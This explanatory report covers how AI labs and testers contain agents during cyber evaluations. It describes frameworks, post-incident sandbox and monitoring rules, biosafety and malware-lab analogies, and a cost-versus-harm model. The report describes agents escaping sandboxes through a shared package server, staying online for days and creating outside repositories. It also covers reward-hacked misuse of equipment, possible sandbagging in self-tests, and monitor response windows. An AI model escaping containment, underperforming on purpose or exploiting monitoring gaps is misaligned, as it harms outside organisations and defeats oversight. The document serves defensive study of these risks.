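Some errors make models look more capable than they are. METR's tasks are cleaner than most real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and agents do worse on messier tasks. METR's human testers also know less about each task than people who do similar work every day, so they take longer, which raises the models' measured time horizons. METR found that fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent horizons by up to 35%. Cheating can also inflate scores, so METR's staff review suspicious runs before publishing a result.

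| Source of error | Usual effect on the estimate | Size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Using a six-month-old horizon | Too low | About 3.2 times at the current pace |
| A jump ahead of the trend | Too low | About 7 months for Mythos Preview |
| Weak elicitation or too few tokens | Too low | Varies by model and task |
| Saturated benchmarks | Too low for the strongest models | Unknown until a harder test exists |
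| Holding back | Too low | Unknown |
| Choice of tasks | Either way | Often a factor of 2 |
| Shape of the fitted curve | Too high | Up to about 1.5 times |
| Clean tasks | Too high for messy work | Varies by task |
| Cheating that reviewers miss | Too high | Unknown |

Overestimates and underestimates of capability don't cancel out. Most overestimates have known causes, and testers can correct for some of them by reviewing runs or fitting a different curve. The largest underestimates come from the new model itself, so testers can't measure them until they run it.

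If a new model's predecessor is six months old and has an eight-hour horizon, the central estimate for the new model is about 25 hours. If the original measurement could be off by a factor of two, the range is roughly 13 to 50 hours. If the new model is as far ahead of the trend as Mythos Preview was, the central estimate rises to nearly 100 hours, and with the same measurement error it could approach 200. The new model might also be no better than its predecessor.

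The extremes would require more than one error in the same direction. A reasonable working range is about 10 to 100 hours, with a surprise more likely at the top than at the bottom. This range is a judgement based on a few measured errors, not a statistical confidence interval, and it covers software tasks in general. Uncertainty about cyber ability is probably greater, since horizons differ between fields.

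Early runs of the new model can narrow the range of capability estimates, mainly by raising its lower end. If the model completes several 40-hour tasks, testers can discard the lower estimates, but failures are much weaker evidence against the higher ones.

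## What rules do AI developers and testers now follow?

Testers have to choose a sandbox for a new model even when they can only estimate that its time horizon is between 10 and 100 hours. AI companies' safety frameworks, which first appeared in 2023, tie precautions to dangerous capabilities, but they mostly cover model release and theft. Developers and testers adopted most of their rules for test environments after the incidents of July 2026.

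### What the safety frameworks cover

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has four thresholds. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the second if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind. The third covers AI systems that have wide access to sensitive assets and could plausibly carry out sabotage. The fourth covers models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

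For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry. It doesn't promise to follow the industry recommendations if other developers don't. Many of the measures guard against misuse of a released model or theft of its weights (the files that contain the trained model). The policy has no threshold for hacking, so it doesn't require extra precautions for strong hacking ability alone.

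OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks cyber capability, along with biological and chemical capabilities and AI self-improvement. A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. Since OpenAI tests its models during development, the Critical tier covers testing in principle, but it applies only once OpenAI has some evidence that a model may be Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* rates GPT-5.6 Sol as High for cyber.

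Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for dangers such as cyberattacks and automated AI research. In the September 2025 version, the company runs early-warning tests with an alert threshold, which should flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next round. The precautions that follow are again mainly securing the weights and deploying the model safely.

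RAND, a US research institute, proposed five security levels for model weights in 2024. It defined each level by the strongest attacker it should stop, from amateurs at SL1 to the highest-priority operations of the most capable states at SL5. A company picks a level according to how much harm a thief could do with the model. Anthropic recommends industry-wide security roughly in line with SL4 for models that cross its second or fourth threshold.

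RAND's levels are designed to prevent the theft of model weights rather than to contain an agent, but some measures do both. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a security drive that began in April, in which the company set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. This makes it harder for a thief to steal the weights and for an agent to reach the internet. But a developer could meet a high RAND level and still run a badly contained evaluation, especially if another company hosts it. Anthropic admits that the drive missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

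### The safety margin Anthropic gave up

Anthropic's original policy (Anthropic, 2023) dealt with containment more directly. It modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on biosafety levels and listed a model escaping on its own during internal use among its "containment risks". The company committed to pause training before a model's capability outstripped the containment measures in place.

To keep that commitment, Anthropic had to notice a dangerous capability before it fully arrived, so it planned for a sixfold margin. A model that passed the tests was supposed to need at least six times as much effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better training methods, to reach the dangerous level. Anthropic planned to test again after each fourfold increase. At the next test, the model should therefore still have been short of the threshold by a factor of

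6 / 4 = 1.5

The margin proved hard to demonstrate. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its policy updates page that its tests in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish the margin, and that its methods couldn't give confident predictions of this kind. Some of its tests had also lacked basic elicitation techniques, which would have made any margin look larger than it was.

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would change a model's results. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed a model to keep the lower level of safeguards if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, but did not specify a number.

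A margin measured in compute would have been an imperfect guide, since models of similar size can differ a lot in capability. But staff could check a number, and the margin required them to act before a model reached the threshold.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026), the company had previously committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate measures in place before the next level. The new version asks developers for a strong argument that the risk is low, and Anthropic promises to delay its own work only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over competitors. The company says it made the change because fixed lists of controls for future models had proved too rigid, and because if one careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about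 AI, objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

In the same month, Anthropic handled one uncertain threshold more cautiously. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. So it published a sabotage risk report anyway, as it had promised to do for every model clearly stronger than Claude Opus 4.5. Taking the precaution early made sense here, though writing a report takes far less work than moving a model's evaluations into stronger sandboxes.

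### Acting before the answer is certain

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for its model Astra. Without waiting to confirm the rating, it began moving Astra to isolated test environments with restricted tools and network access, and paused internal work on the model that did not meet the new requirements.

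OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed 25 days later that Astra was the company's first Critical model. By then OpenAI had more evidence, including expert tests in which Astra built a working chain of exploits against a hardened browser. If OpenAI had kept its old rules until it was sure, it would have run Astra for those 25 days under precautions meant for a weaker model.

Even so, the Critical rules did not yet apply to Astra during the evaluations that caused concern. A rule triggered by a test result can't add safeguards to the test that produced it, however quickly the company reacts.

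OpenAI has closed much of this gap for cyber work. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the strictest security safeguards now cover all work involving Astra and all other cyber-related work. The next model should therefore start its first cyber evaluation under those safeguards, whatever its expected score.

The changes have caused considerable delays. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In mid-August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting for environments that met the new standard. OpenAI did not restart its largest planned run until 28 August.

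### OpenAI's rules for test environments

Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

The lasting rules address the weakness that the package server exposed. High-risk or untrusted code must run in a virtual-machine sandbox, where technical controls block it from reaching the internet directly or through another service. The sandbox and the wider cluster enforce separate network restrictions, so a single failure should not give the code internet access. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that these sandboxes can still reach, and adding controls to stop a workload from changing its own network boundary.

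As an exception, high-risk work may still use a service that supplies cached internet content where a specific workflow needs it. OpenAI already had a centrally controlled web cache before the incident, and in May agents used it to create a repository on an outside site. The company has since tightened its network controls, but any service that many sandboxes share needs the same scrutiny as the package server.

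OpenAI sets a separate threshold for monitoring, which it now requires for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra-class models, it requires monitoring for every use with tools. Detectors first inspect the model's internal activity at each token. They pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's available reasoning, its tool use and the full sequence of events. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the runs it covers, although the figure varies a lot.

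OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after the monitors surface something worrying. For the most severe alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If they can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, they are expected to pause the activity. If both targets are met, an agent could continue for up to an hour after the first sign of trouble:

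30 + 30 = 60 minutes

An hour may be too long for an agent that can do harm with a single action, such as publishing a malicious package, though it is much shorter than the 11 days that OpenAI took to notice its agents were back online in July. OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page.

The more important change is that when staff are unsure about a severe alert, they must show that it is false before letting the run continue. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff let the ExploitGym run continue although responders had traced an alert to it. That alert was real, but the new rule would have helped only if the monitoring system had classed it as severe. The rule's effect therefore depends heavily on how OpenAI sets the severity levels.

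### Anthropic's rules for itself and its partners

Anthropic's new rules apply to every cyber evaluation in which an outside organisation tests a pre-release model with reduced cyber safeguards, and Anthropic follows the same rules internally. Because the rules depend on the type of task, no one has to estimate the model's capability before applying them. Anthropic reasons that these tests reward persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times.

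By default, evaluations must run in a hardened sandbox with no outside connection except to the model's API, and the access keys must stay outside the sandbox. Testers must verify this setup before every evaluation, a check that would probably have caught the open connection in Irregular's environments. If an evaluation needs the internet, Anthropic will work with the tester to find out whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes outside its scope.

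Before an evaluation starts, testers should also let the model look for weaknesses in its own sandbox. The model reviews the configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, the model has no internet access, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds the first. This is a sensible test because it uses the same model the sandbox has to contain. But it is also a capability test, so a model that makes little effort or deliberately underperforms would make a weak sandbox look strong. If the model finds no way out, that result is most useful alongside other evidence that the sandbox is secure.

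Testers are also required to confirm that each task is solvable in principle, because agents given impossible tasks often look for answers elsewhere. This is fairly easy if the testers planted the solution themselves, but much harder for realistic tests. AISI planted no route into its Zero Energy range, so it had no intended solution to check before a model solved it. Applying this requirement strictly could rule out some of the most informative tests. For those, it may be better to treat solvability as unknown and rely on stronger barriers.

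Each prompt must also state which targets and actions are in scope. Anthropic wants testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as telling the agent not to access the internet, rather than as claims about the environment, such as telling it that it has no access. If the environment is misconfigured, an instruction still applies, but a claim becomes false and may lead the agent to doubt that the systems it finds are real. Neither kind of wording can block the agent's actions, so clear wording can only supplement the sandbox.

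Finally, a monitor that has been given the exercise's scope must watch the agent's reasoning, actions and network activity during the run. If the agent breaks the rules, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise. In its own evaluations, Anthropic uses a classifier to block an attempted escape before the command executes. Before July, Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

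Anthropic's review of recent internal evaluations supports the emphasis on checking. In the runs that used its sandbox tooling, Anthropic found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach off-limits outside resources. It did find that models had made use of various configuration mistakes, but none led to a compromise of outside systems.

### How the rules compare

AISI now requires testers to justify internet access in a cyber range, where it used to be standard. The institute already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, but not in its cyber tests, even though those gave agents a reason to attack things. It is now adding these controls to its ranges, along with live monitoring and checks that tasks can be solved by the intended route.

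| | OpenAI | Anthropic and its partners | AISI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Strictest barriers: Astra-class models and all cyber work. Monitoring: tool use in training and tests at or above GPT-5.6 Sol's capability | Cyber evaluations of pre-release models with reduced safeguards | Any request for internet access in a cyber range |
| Barrier | Virtual machine; no direct or indirect internet for high-risk work | Hardened sandbox connected only to the model's API | Virtual machine with fine-grained network controls |
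| Monitoring | Internal activity, reasoning and actions | Reasoning, actions and network activity, live | Live, able to flag or block actions |
| Who decides | Paged teams are expected to pause a run unless the alert is false | The monitor ends the run and alerts a person; Anthropic works with partners on internet access | Not named in its incident report |
| When reviewed | Framework revision planned, no date given | Isolation checked before each evaluation; no date for reviewing the rules | No date given in its incident report |

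Rules based on the type of task are easier to apply to an untested model, because testers know when they are about to run a cyber evaluation even if they don't know how well the model will do. But these rules treat strong and weak models alike. A model that can barely write a script gets the same hardened sandbox as Astra, which wastes effort and may encourage people to look for exemptions.

OpenAI's monitoring rule applies to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company has already measured. A new flagship model will almost certainly meet that threshold, so staff don't need a precise estimate of its capability to know that the rule applies. Smaller or more specialised models are harder to compare with Sol. OpenAI doesn't explain in its announcement how staff should do this, and a model that is weaker than Sol overall might be better at hacking. The rule covering all cyber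 work would still require strong barriers for such a model in a cyber test, but not in an ordinary coding evaluation.

None of the three organisations weakens the barriers in cyber tests because a model has behaved well. OpenAI gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated environment that also contained tempting security targets. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to access those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI still designated Astra as Critical and kept monitoring as a second layer of defence. That seems right, because the test was modelled on one known incident and Astra may behave differently in situations the test didn't include.

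The rules are also vague about when reviews should happen. AISI's July incident happened partly because the institute kept an old decision about internet access after models had improved. A rule that applies to every cyber evaluation is less likely to go out of date in this way, but a virtual machine that is strong enough for Astra may still be too weak for its successor. OpenAI regularly tests its sandboxes with its own models, which partly makes up for the lack of a fixed review date.

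### Anthropic's higher risk ratings

Anthropic's policy also requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months assessing the overall danger from its models. In the August 2026 report, Anthropic raised two of its four risk ratings, though neither went above "low". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing the recent cyber incidents.

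According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the report, the rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons also worsened after Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers. The rating for automated AI research stayed at "low", but with less conviction, because Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated. The risk from novel weapons also stayed at "low", with substantial uncertainty.

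Anthropic raised the rating when an incident or a newly discovered gap showed that it had been too confident. When its tests only became less informative, it kept the rating and expressed more doubt. This can mislead anyone who reads the rating alone, since "low" can mean either that good tests found little danger or that the tests are no longer good enough to measure the danger.

According to the commentary, offensive cyber is the biggest driver of change in the report, although it has no chapter, rating or threshold of its own. Anthropic's policy also doesn't link ratings to particular sandboxes, so a move from "very low" to "low" may influence executives but doesn't require an evaluation team to change anything. The practical changes came from separate rules that Anthropic announced at the end of August.

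### Who decides, and who checks

OpenAI accepts that it should have responded faster to the early signs of trouble. It is now writing a protocol that specifies which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can pause a run, isolate a system or approve a restart. Restart approval is important because the cyber evaluations had resumed on 7 July, a day before agents got back online.

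OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a group of internal safety leaders that sits above the response teams, assesses whether safeguards are adequate and advises management. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provides oversight. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and any decisions that follow from it, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body. The board and the trust must also approve any report that relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous.

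Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The trust can also request a review. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving a nearly unredacted copy.

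In an early example of outside review, METR (2026) wrote two reviews of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report, one of the text it originally received and one that anticipated the company's changes. METR recommended that people read the first. Publishing both lets readers see what Anthropic changed after outsiders examined its reasoning.

These reviews cover a company's overall argument, often months after the evaluations behind it. No outside body has to approve the containment of an individual AI evaluation beforehand, whereas a biosafety committee does this for much pathogen research. METR's investigations after the July incidents were also retrospective, and the companies agreed to them voluntarily.

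Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company, with deeper access to models and internal information than outside testers usually get. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated on 19 October, Anthropic (2026) promises a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support such evaluators, including who would pay them and how to protect their independence. Embedded evaluators could see a test environment before a run begins, but for containment it probably matters more whether they could stop the run.

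Laws also put some pressure on developers. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. But laws written around released models may not cover the models that testers most need to contain. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not apply to the internal research model that carried out most of the attack, because OpenAI never intended to release it.

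## How far does the comparison with biosafety hold?

In 2023, Anthropic based its AI Safety Levels loosely on biosafety levels, and others have since borrowed the idea for different purposes. Anthropic said in its announcement that the levels were meant for catastrophic risks, where a model directly causes large-scale devastation, either because someone misuses it or because it acts on its own against its designers' intent.

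In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 1.0*, each level covered both a capability threshold and the safeguards a model past it would need. Biosafety uses separate terms, "risk group" for the hazard and "biosafety level" for the safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) used "ASL Standards" for the safeguards alone. But the required standard still depended mainly on the model, and much less on what a tester planned to do with it.

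A US proposal from November, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), uses the comparison to argue for regulation. Federal agencies would define AI hazard levels modeled on the CDC's biosafety levels and the Department of Energy's nuclear hazard categories. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

The essay *Biorisk is an unhelpful analogy for AI risk* argues that the two dangers differ too much for such borrowing. Pathogens attack bodies, which change little and are increasingly well understood. AI can do harm through computer systems, infrastructure, markets and political institutions, few of which are known to be robust. The essay also argues that laboratory researchers accept precautions because their own health is at stake. AI testers have less of this incentive, since most of the organisations harmed in 2026 were outsiders.

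The argument about bodies and institutions concerns the consequences of an escape more than its likelihood. Testers can try to list the ways out of a sandbox, but they can't list everything an agent might do outside it. This makes the consequences hard to rate on a scale like WHO's, but it doesn't make the barriers harder to choose. According to the essay, the comparison can still be useful to people who understand its limits.

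### What carries over

The most useful idea to borrow from biosafety is that a containment level depends on the procedure as well as the material being handled. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) takes a similar position without relying on biology. It defines a sandbox by eight components, including the system under test, the simulated environment, the boundary, the monitoring and the means of intervening. A model drafting release notes is therefore in a different sandbox from the same model searching an operating system for flaws, even if the virtual machine is identical.

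In both fields, containment can also fail when people misjudge the hazard, even if the barriers are sound. CDC's BSL-3 rooms did not protect staff who had carried live anthrax out of them, believing it was dead. AISI's virtual machines held in July, but the institute had underestimated what its agents would do with the internet access it gave them.

Both fields need to review their levels when the evidence changes, but AI testers need to do so much more often. The oldest safety data on the yellow fever vaccine strain are still useful because the strain has changed little, but an AI model's record becomes less and less useful for judging its successors. At the current pace, time horizons grow about tenfold between annual reviews. A time horizon doesn't measure danger directly, and a new pathogen can also appear without warning, but biosafety committees don't have to expect the organisms on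 their lists to become several times more capable every year.

### Hazards that search for a way out

A pathogen escapes when someone spills it, inhales it or sends it to the wrong place, not by looking for gaps in its containment. Most software doesn't look for gaps either. As Lu points out, when a conventional program fails a test, a developer has to change it before it can try a new strategy. An agent can revise its own strategy and try again many times within one run, and OpenAI's agents also learned from each other's runs.

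Pathogens adapt too. Bacteria evolve resistance to drugs, and a weakened strain can regain its virulence. But ordinary laboratory work doesn't breed pathogens that are better at escaping from laboratories, because evolution favours whatever reproduces best in its surroundings. A virus growing in a flask isn't selected for getting through the air filter, because any particles that got through would not return to the flask to multiply.

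Training AI models is a closer counterpart to evolution. OpenAI's research model sometimes earned rewards for misusing equipment to get round an obstacle, so training selected for behaviour that the sandbox then had to stop. The nearest biological equivalent is research that deliberately selects for dangerous traits, such as Fouchier's work on bird flu in ferrets. In *Regulate or die!*, Honigsbaum (2026) likens recent warnings about AI to the debate over these experiments. The parallel with training preserves part of the comparison with biosafety, but it directs AI testers to the area of biosafety where experts disagree most.

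### One flaw in many copies

Evaluation teams usually create thousands of sandboxes from the same template, so a flaw in one is a flaw in all of them. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a sandbox has a flaw the agent can exploit, and testers run 1,000 sandboxes. If a different team had built each one independently, about ten would fail, and the chance of at least one failure would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996%

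If all 1,000 sandboxes are copies, there is a 99% chance that none can fail in this way and a 1% chance that all of them can. The average number of flawed sandboxes is ten, the same as if they had been built independently, but with copies the failures come all at once. A clean record is also weaker evidence with copies, because a thousand uneventful runs in identical sandboxes are closer to one long test of a single design than to a thousand separate tests.

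Shared flaws weaken layered barriers too. Two independent barriers that each have a 1% chance of failing will both fail 0.01% of the time. If they depend on the same faulty component, the chance that both fail could be as high as 1%.

Laboratories can also repeat the same flaw. Dugway, for example, used the same inadequate test on batch after batch of anthrax. But a torn glove affects only one laboratory, whereas a flaw in a sandbox is present in every identical copy. Copying also lets testers repair every sandbox at once when they find a flaw, while Pirbright's leaking pipes needed money and building work.

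### How malware laboratories contain hostile code

Security researchers have for decades run malware, software written to do harm, in laboratories to see what it does. People who write malware expect this, so some malware checks whether it is in a virtual machine and stops working if it is. In this way it is more like an agent that recognises a test than like any pathogen.

Computer security researchers borrowed from biosafety well before Anthropic did. *A Plan for Malware Containment in the DETER Testbed* (Ostrenga, Schwab and Braden, 2007) sorted malware into four classes that loosely matched the biosafety levels. DETER was a shared US facility for security experiments. Class 1 malware never changed and was recognised by virus scanners. Class 2 malware changed its form but stayed recognisable once decrypted. Class 3 malware either had forms with no known signature or infected parts of the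 hardware. Class 4 was unknown malware, including newly discovered samples.

BSL-4 is mainly for pathogens known to be lethal, but DETER's class 4 was for anything unidentified. DETER's plan fully supported only classes 1 and 2, and left class 4 to completely isolated rooms. Staff would scan each sample before an experiment and would not go ahead if the scanner didn't recognise it. AI testers have no equivalent scanner for a new model, so under DETER's rules every first evaluation would be class 4.

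DETER also treated an experiment's results as contaminated. Staff would scan and clean the log files before releasing them, and wipe the disks before anyone else used the machines. Until then, the facility had lost isolation only when people made experimental changes to its control software.

Complete isolation has the same drawback for malware as for agents. Much malware does nothing until it receives instructions from its operators over the internet. Kreibich, Weaver and colleagues (2011), in *GQ*, described a malware "farm" that they had run for six years to get around this problem. They set the containment of each new sample in stages:

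1. They blocked all contact with the outside world and redirected the sample's traffic to a "sink" server, which accepted everything but gave no meaningful answer.
2. They studied what the sample had tried to do, and separated requests for instructions from attacks.
3. They let through only the requests they understood and believed safe, defined as narrowly as possible.
4. They ran the sample again and repeated the process until it worked normally while its attacks stayed inside.

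Their approach lets analysts start before they know what a sample can do, since each permission depends on behaviour they have already seen. It also exposed mistakes in common beliefs. According to many articles in 2008, certain relay machines in the Storm network of infected computers did nothing malicious themselves. The team had permitted only the traffic it understood, so it noticed when Storm's operators tried to use the relays to plant malicious code in websites. A policy based on the published view would have let those attacks through.

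Kreibich and colleagues became doubtful about choosing containment by a sample's family because other people's labels were often inconsistent. One specimen behaved sometimes like one family and sometimes like another. Assigning an AI model a containment level based on its developer or predecessor may be unreliable for similar reasons.

Even narrow permissions could be a mistake. The team once let a malware sample send a single harmless test email, and the team's machines ended up on a public blocklist because Google had recognised the greeting the malware used.

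AI testers can't simply copy this approach. A malware sample is usually a fixed program, and any new strategy has to come from its human operators. An agent can devise its own strategy during a run, and may do something different the next time. Kreibich and colleagues also assumed that malware could not break out of its virtual machine, which is much harder to assume about an agent whose task is to find new exploits. They were confident of preventing harm only as long as they could tell attacks from ordinary instructions, and an agent that browses the web could use the same kind of request for both.

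The Botlab team had already reached that limit with its platform for studying networks that send spam. It stopped analysing new samples after concluding that even a harmless-looking message might cause other infected machines to do damage.

Malware research also offers useful methods, but weaker evidence that people follow them. Rossow, Dietrich and colleagues, in *Prudent Practices for Designing Malware Experiments*, reviewed 36 academic papers from 2006 to 2011 and found that 71% described no safety precautions. Some teams may have taken precautions without mentioning them, but readers couldn't check.

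### A structure without proven failure rates

Biosafety levels are based largely on expert judgement. Researchers have tested some of the individual precautions, but they can't tell from infection records how much protection a whole level adds. AI testers who copy the four levels therefore get a sensible way to organise precautions, but no data on how often each level fails.

AI schemes have the same weakness. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), which sorts biological AI systems into risk tiers, calls its tiers a heuristic for coordinating governance, not a validated scoring system. According to UNRIC's *AI explained*, a UN panel found that the world's 40 or more AI governance frameworks and ethical guidelines are rarely tested to see whether they work.

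The objection is correct, but AI testers are in a better position to fix the problem. Nobody can ethically expose hundreds of technicians to a pathogen to find out how well a room protects them. Testers can let a model attack a sandbox hundreds of times, provided that a second barrier surrounds the first. If the true escape rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no escapes in 300 independent attempts would be

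0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

If the model really tried, 300 failed attempts would be fairly good evidence that its success rate is below 1%. Lu adds that checking a safety condition can be easier than solving the agent's task. For example, a verifier can confirm from a network record that a control blocked a test connection without knowing how the agent might attack.

A failure rate measured in this way would apply only to one model in one configuration. It would have to be measured again for each new model, whereas a well-tested air filter stays useful for years.

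### Law, inspection and reporting

Biosafety has much more legal force behind it, though less than people outside the field may assume.

| | Biological laboratories | AI evaluations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal force | The US manual is advisory. NIH's rules bind institutions it funds for the research they cover, and select-agent rules are law. | Mostly company policy, with some legal duties in the EU and California |
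| Approval beforehand | An institutional committee, for research under NIH's rules | No outside approval of individual evaluations |
| Inspection | Regulators inspect laboratories that work with the most dangerous pathogens | Outside reviews by agreement, often after an incident |
| Reporting | Releases of select agents in the US; all exposures to pathogens in risk group 2 or above in Canada | Largely voluntary for tests of unreleased models |

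*Biorisk is an unhelpful analogy for AI risk* says that AI has no reporting standards and no body to receive reports. This claim is now somewhat out of date. *BioTIER* (2026) notes that the EU's obligations for general-purpose models came into force in August 2025, and Lu cites joint guidance from three US agencies on handling incidents during training and evaluation. But the US guidance is only advisory, and the EU's reporting rules may not cover models that a company never intends to release.

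The virologist Angela Rasmussen finds it absurd that AI companies regulate themselves while virologists answer to institutional, local, federal and sometimes international rules. *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons* (Rasmussen, 2026) retells the year's AI incidents as a series of virus leaks and imagines the public demanding outside oversight almost at once. Her complaint is fair, but her claim that virologists "are not allowed to take catastrophic risks" is too generous to her own field. Defra licensed and inspected Pirbright, and foot-and-mouth virus still escaped. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* also warns that AI may increase the number of hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories working at the margins of standard safety rules.

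Several proposals would give AI rules more force. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the US Senate for binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits. Stiffler (2026) reports in *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* that the senator proposed mandatory standards and continuous independent testing in October. For evaluations, the most important question is whether such rules would apply before release. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that they should also cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view.

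The November proposal for federal hazard levels would go further and place government examiners inside the leading companies, with full access to models and facilities. Its six-month deadline for agencies to publish the levels looks optimistic. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) said, in comments on another plan, that there were still no agreed methods for evaluating cyber capability or loss of control, and no certified assessors to apply them. It predicted that developing the methods and certifying assessors would take years. An agency could publish a numbered scale much sooner, but examiners would have no agreed way to decide which level a new model belonged to.

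## How can a containment level be chosen under uncertainty?

Testers can't wait for an agreed scale, because developers keep releasing new models. For now they have to combine existing practice with their own judgement about how much containment is worth the resources it takes.

AISI advises that more capable models and higher-stakes evaluations need more secure sandboxes. Anthropic starts cyber evaluations offline and has testers check the sandbox first. This guidance gives a general direction but leaves open how much delay an extra barrier is worth. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI promised to review how it identifies higher-risk evaluations and assesses requests for internet access. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) treats best practice as something developers and institutes still have to establish, which could later inform formal standards.

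The formula below uses expected loss, a standard tool of decision theory. Its application to containment levels, the table of capability against autonomy, and all the numbers in the examples are illustrations, not anyone's official policy. The "rule of three" is a standard statistical result, and the staged test at the end mostly arranges existing practices in a sequence.

### Weighing cost against harm

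Anthropic divides the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. An evaluation has the same two parts, but the testers don't know which kind of model they have. One reasonable rule is to choose the containment level *L* with the lowest value of

K(L) + Σ p(c) · q(L, c) · D(c)

*K* is the cost of containment, *p* is the probability that the model belongs to capability class *c*, *q* is the chance of a release at that level, and *D* is the damage a release would do. The sum is over all capability classes. A release here means any agent action that affects real people or systems outside the test.

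The cost *K* includes delay and lost information as well as money. The chance *q* covers the whole evaluation, which may have hundreds of runs, so a figure for a single run would be far too low. *D* has to include harm to outsiders because other organisations suffer most of the damage from a release. Testers pay for containment, so if they count only their own losses, they will choose too little of it.

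Suppose there are three capability classes. A low-capability model can't reliably exploit even known flaws. A medium one can, and can break into weakly defended networks. A high one may be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems. The testers can choose between three levels:

- Level A is an ordinary container with no internet connection, and staff read the logs afterwards.
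- Level B is a virtual machine with no outbound access through any tool or service, and an automated monitor watches the runs.
- Level C adds a second, independent network barrier, a monitor that can block actions, and a person on duty with the authority to stop everything.

The second barrier is there in case the first fails. OpenAI reported that in July two of its agents separately took control of the virtual machine around their sandboxes. Separate network controls stopped one of them for a while, until the shared package server failed as a barrier.

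| | Cost | Chance of release, low | Medium | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level A | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Level B | 2 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Level C | 6 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Damage from a release | – | 1 | 20 | 1,000 |

If the testers think the model is 70% likely to be low, 25% medium and 5% high, the total for level A is

0 + (0.70 × 0.01 × 1) + (0.25 × 0.1 × 20) + (0.05 × 0.5 × 1,000) ≈ 25.5

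The same calculation gives 12.1 for level B and 7.0 for level C, so C is best. Testers who considered only the most likely class would have chosen A, because containing a low-capability model at C costs 6 and prevents almost no damage.

Different beliefs about the model lead to different levels:

| Probability of low, medium, high | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C | Best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
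| 70%, 25%, 5% | 25.5 | 12.1 | 7.0 | C |
| 85%, 14%, 1% | 5.3 | 4.1 | 6.2 | B |
| 90%, 9.8%, 0.2% | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.0 | A |

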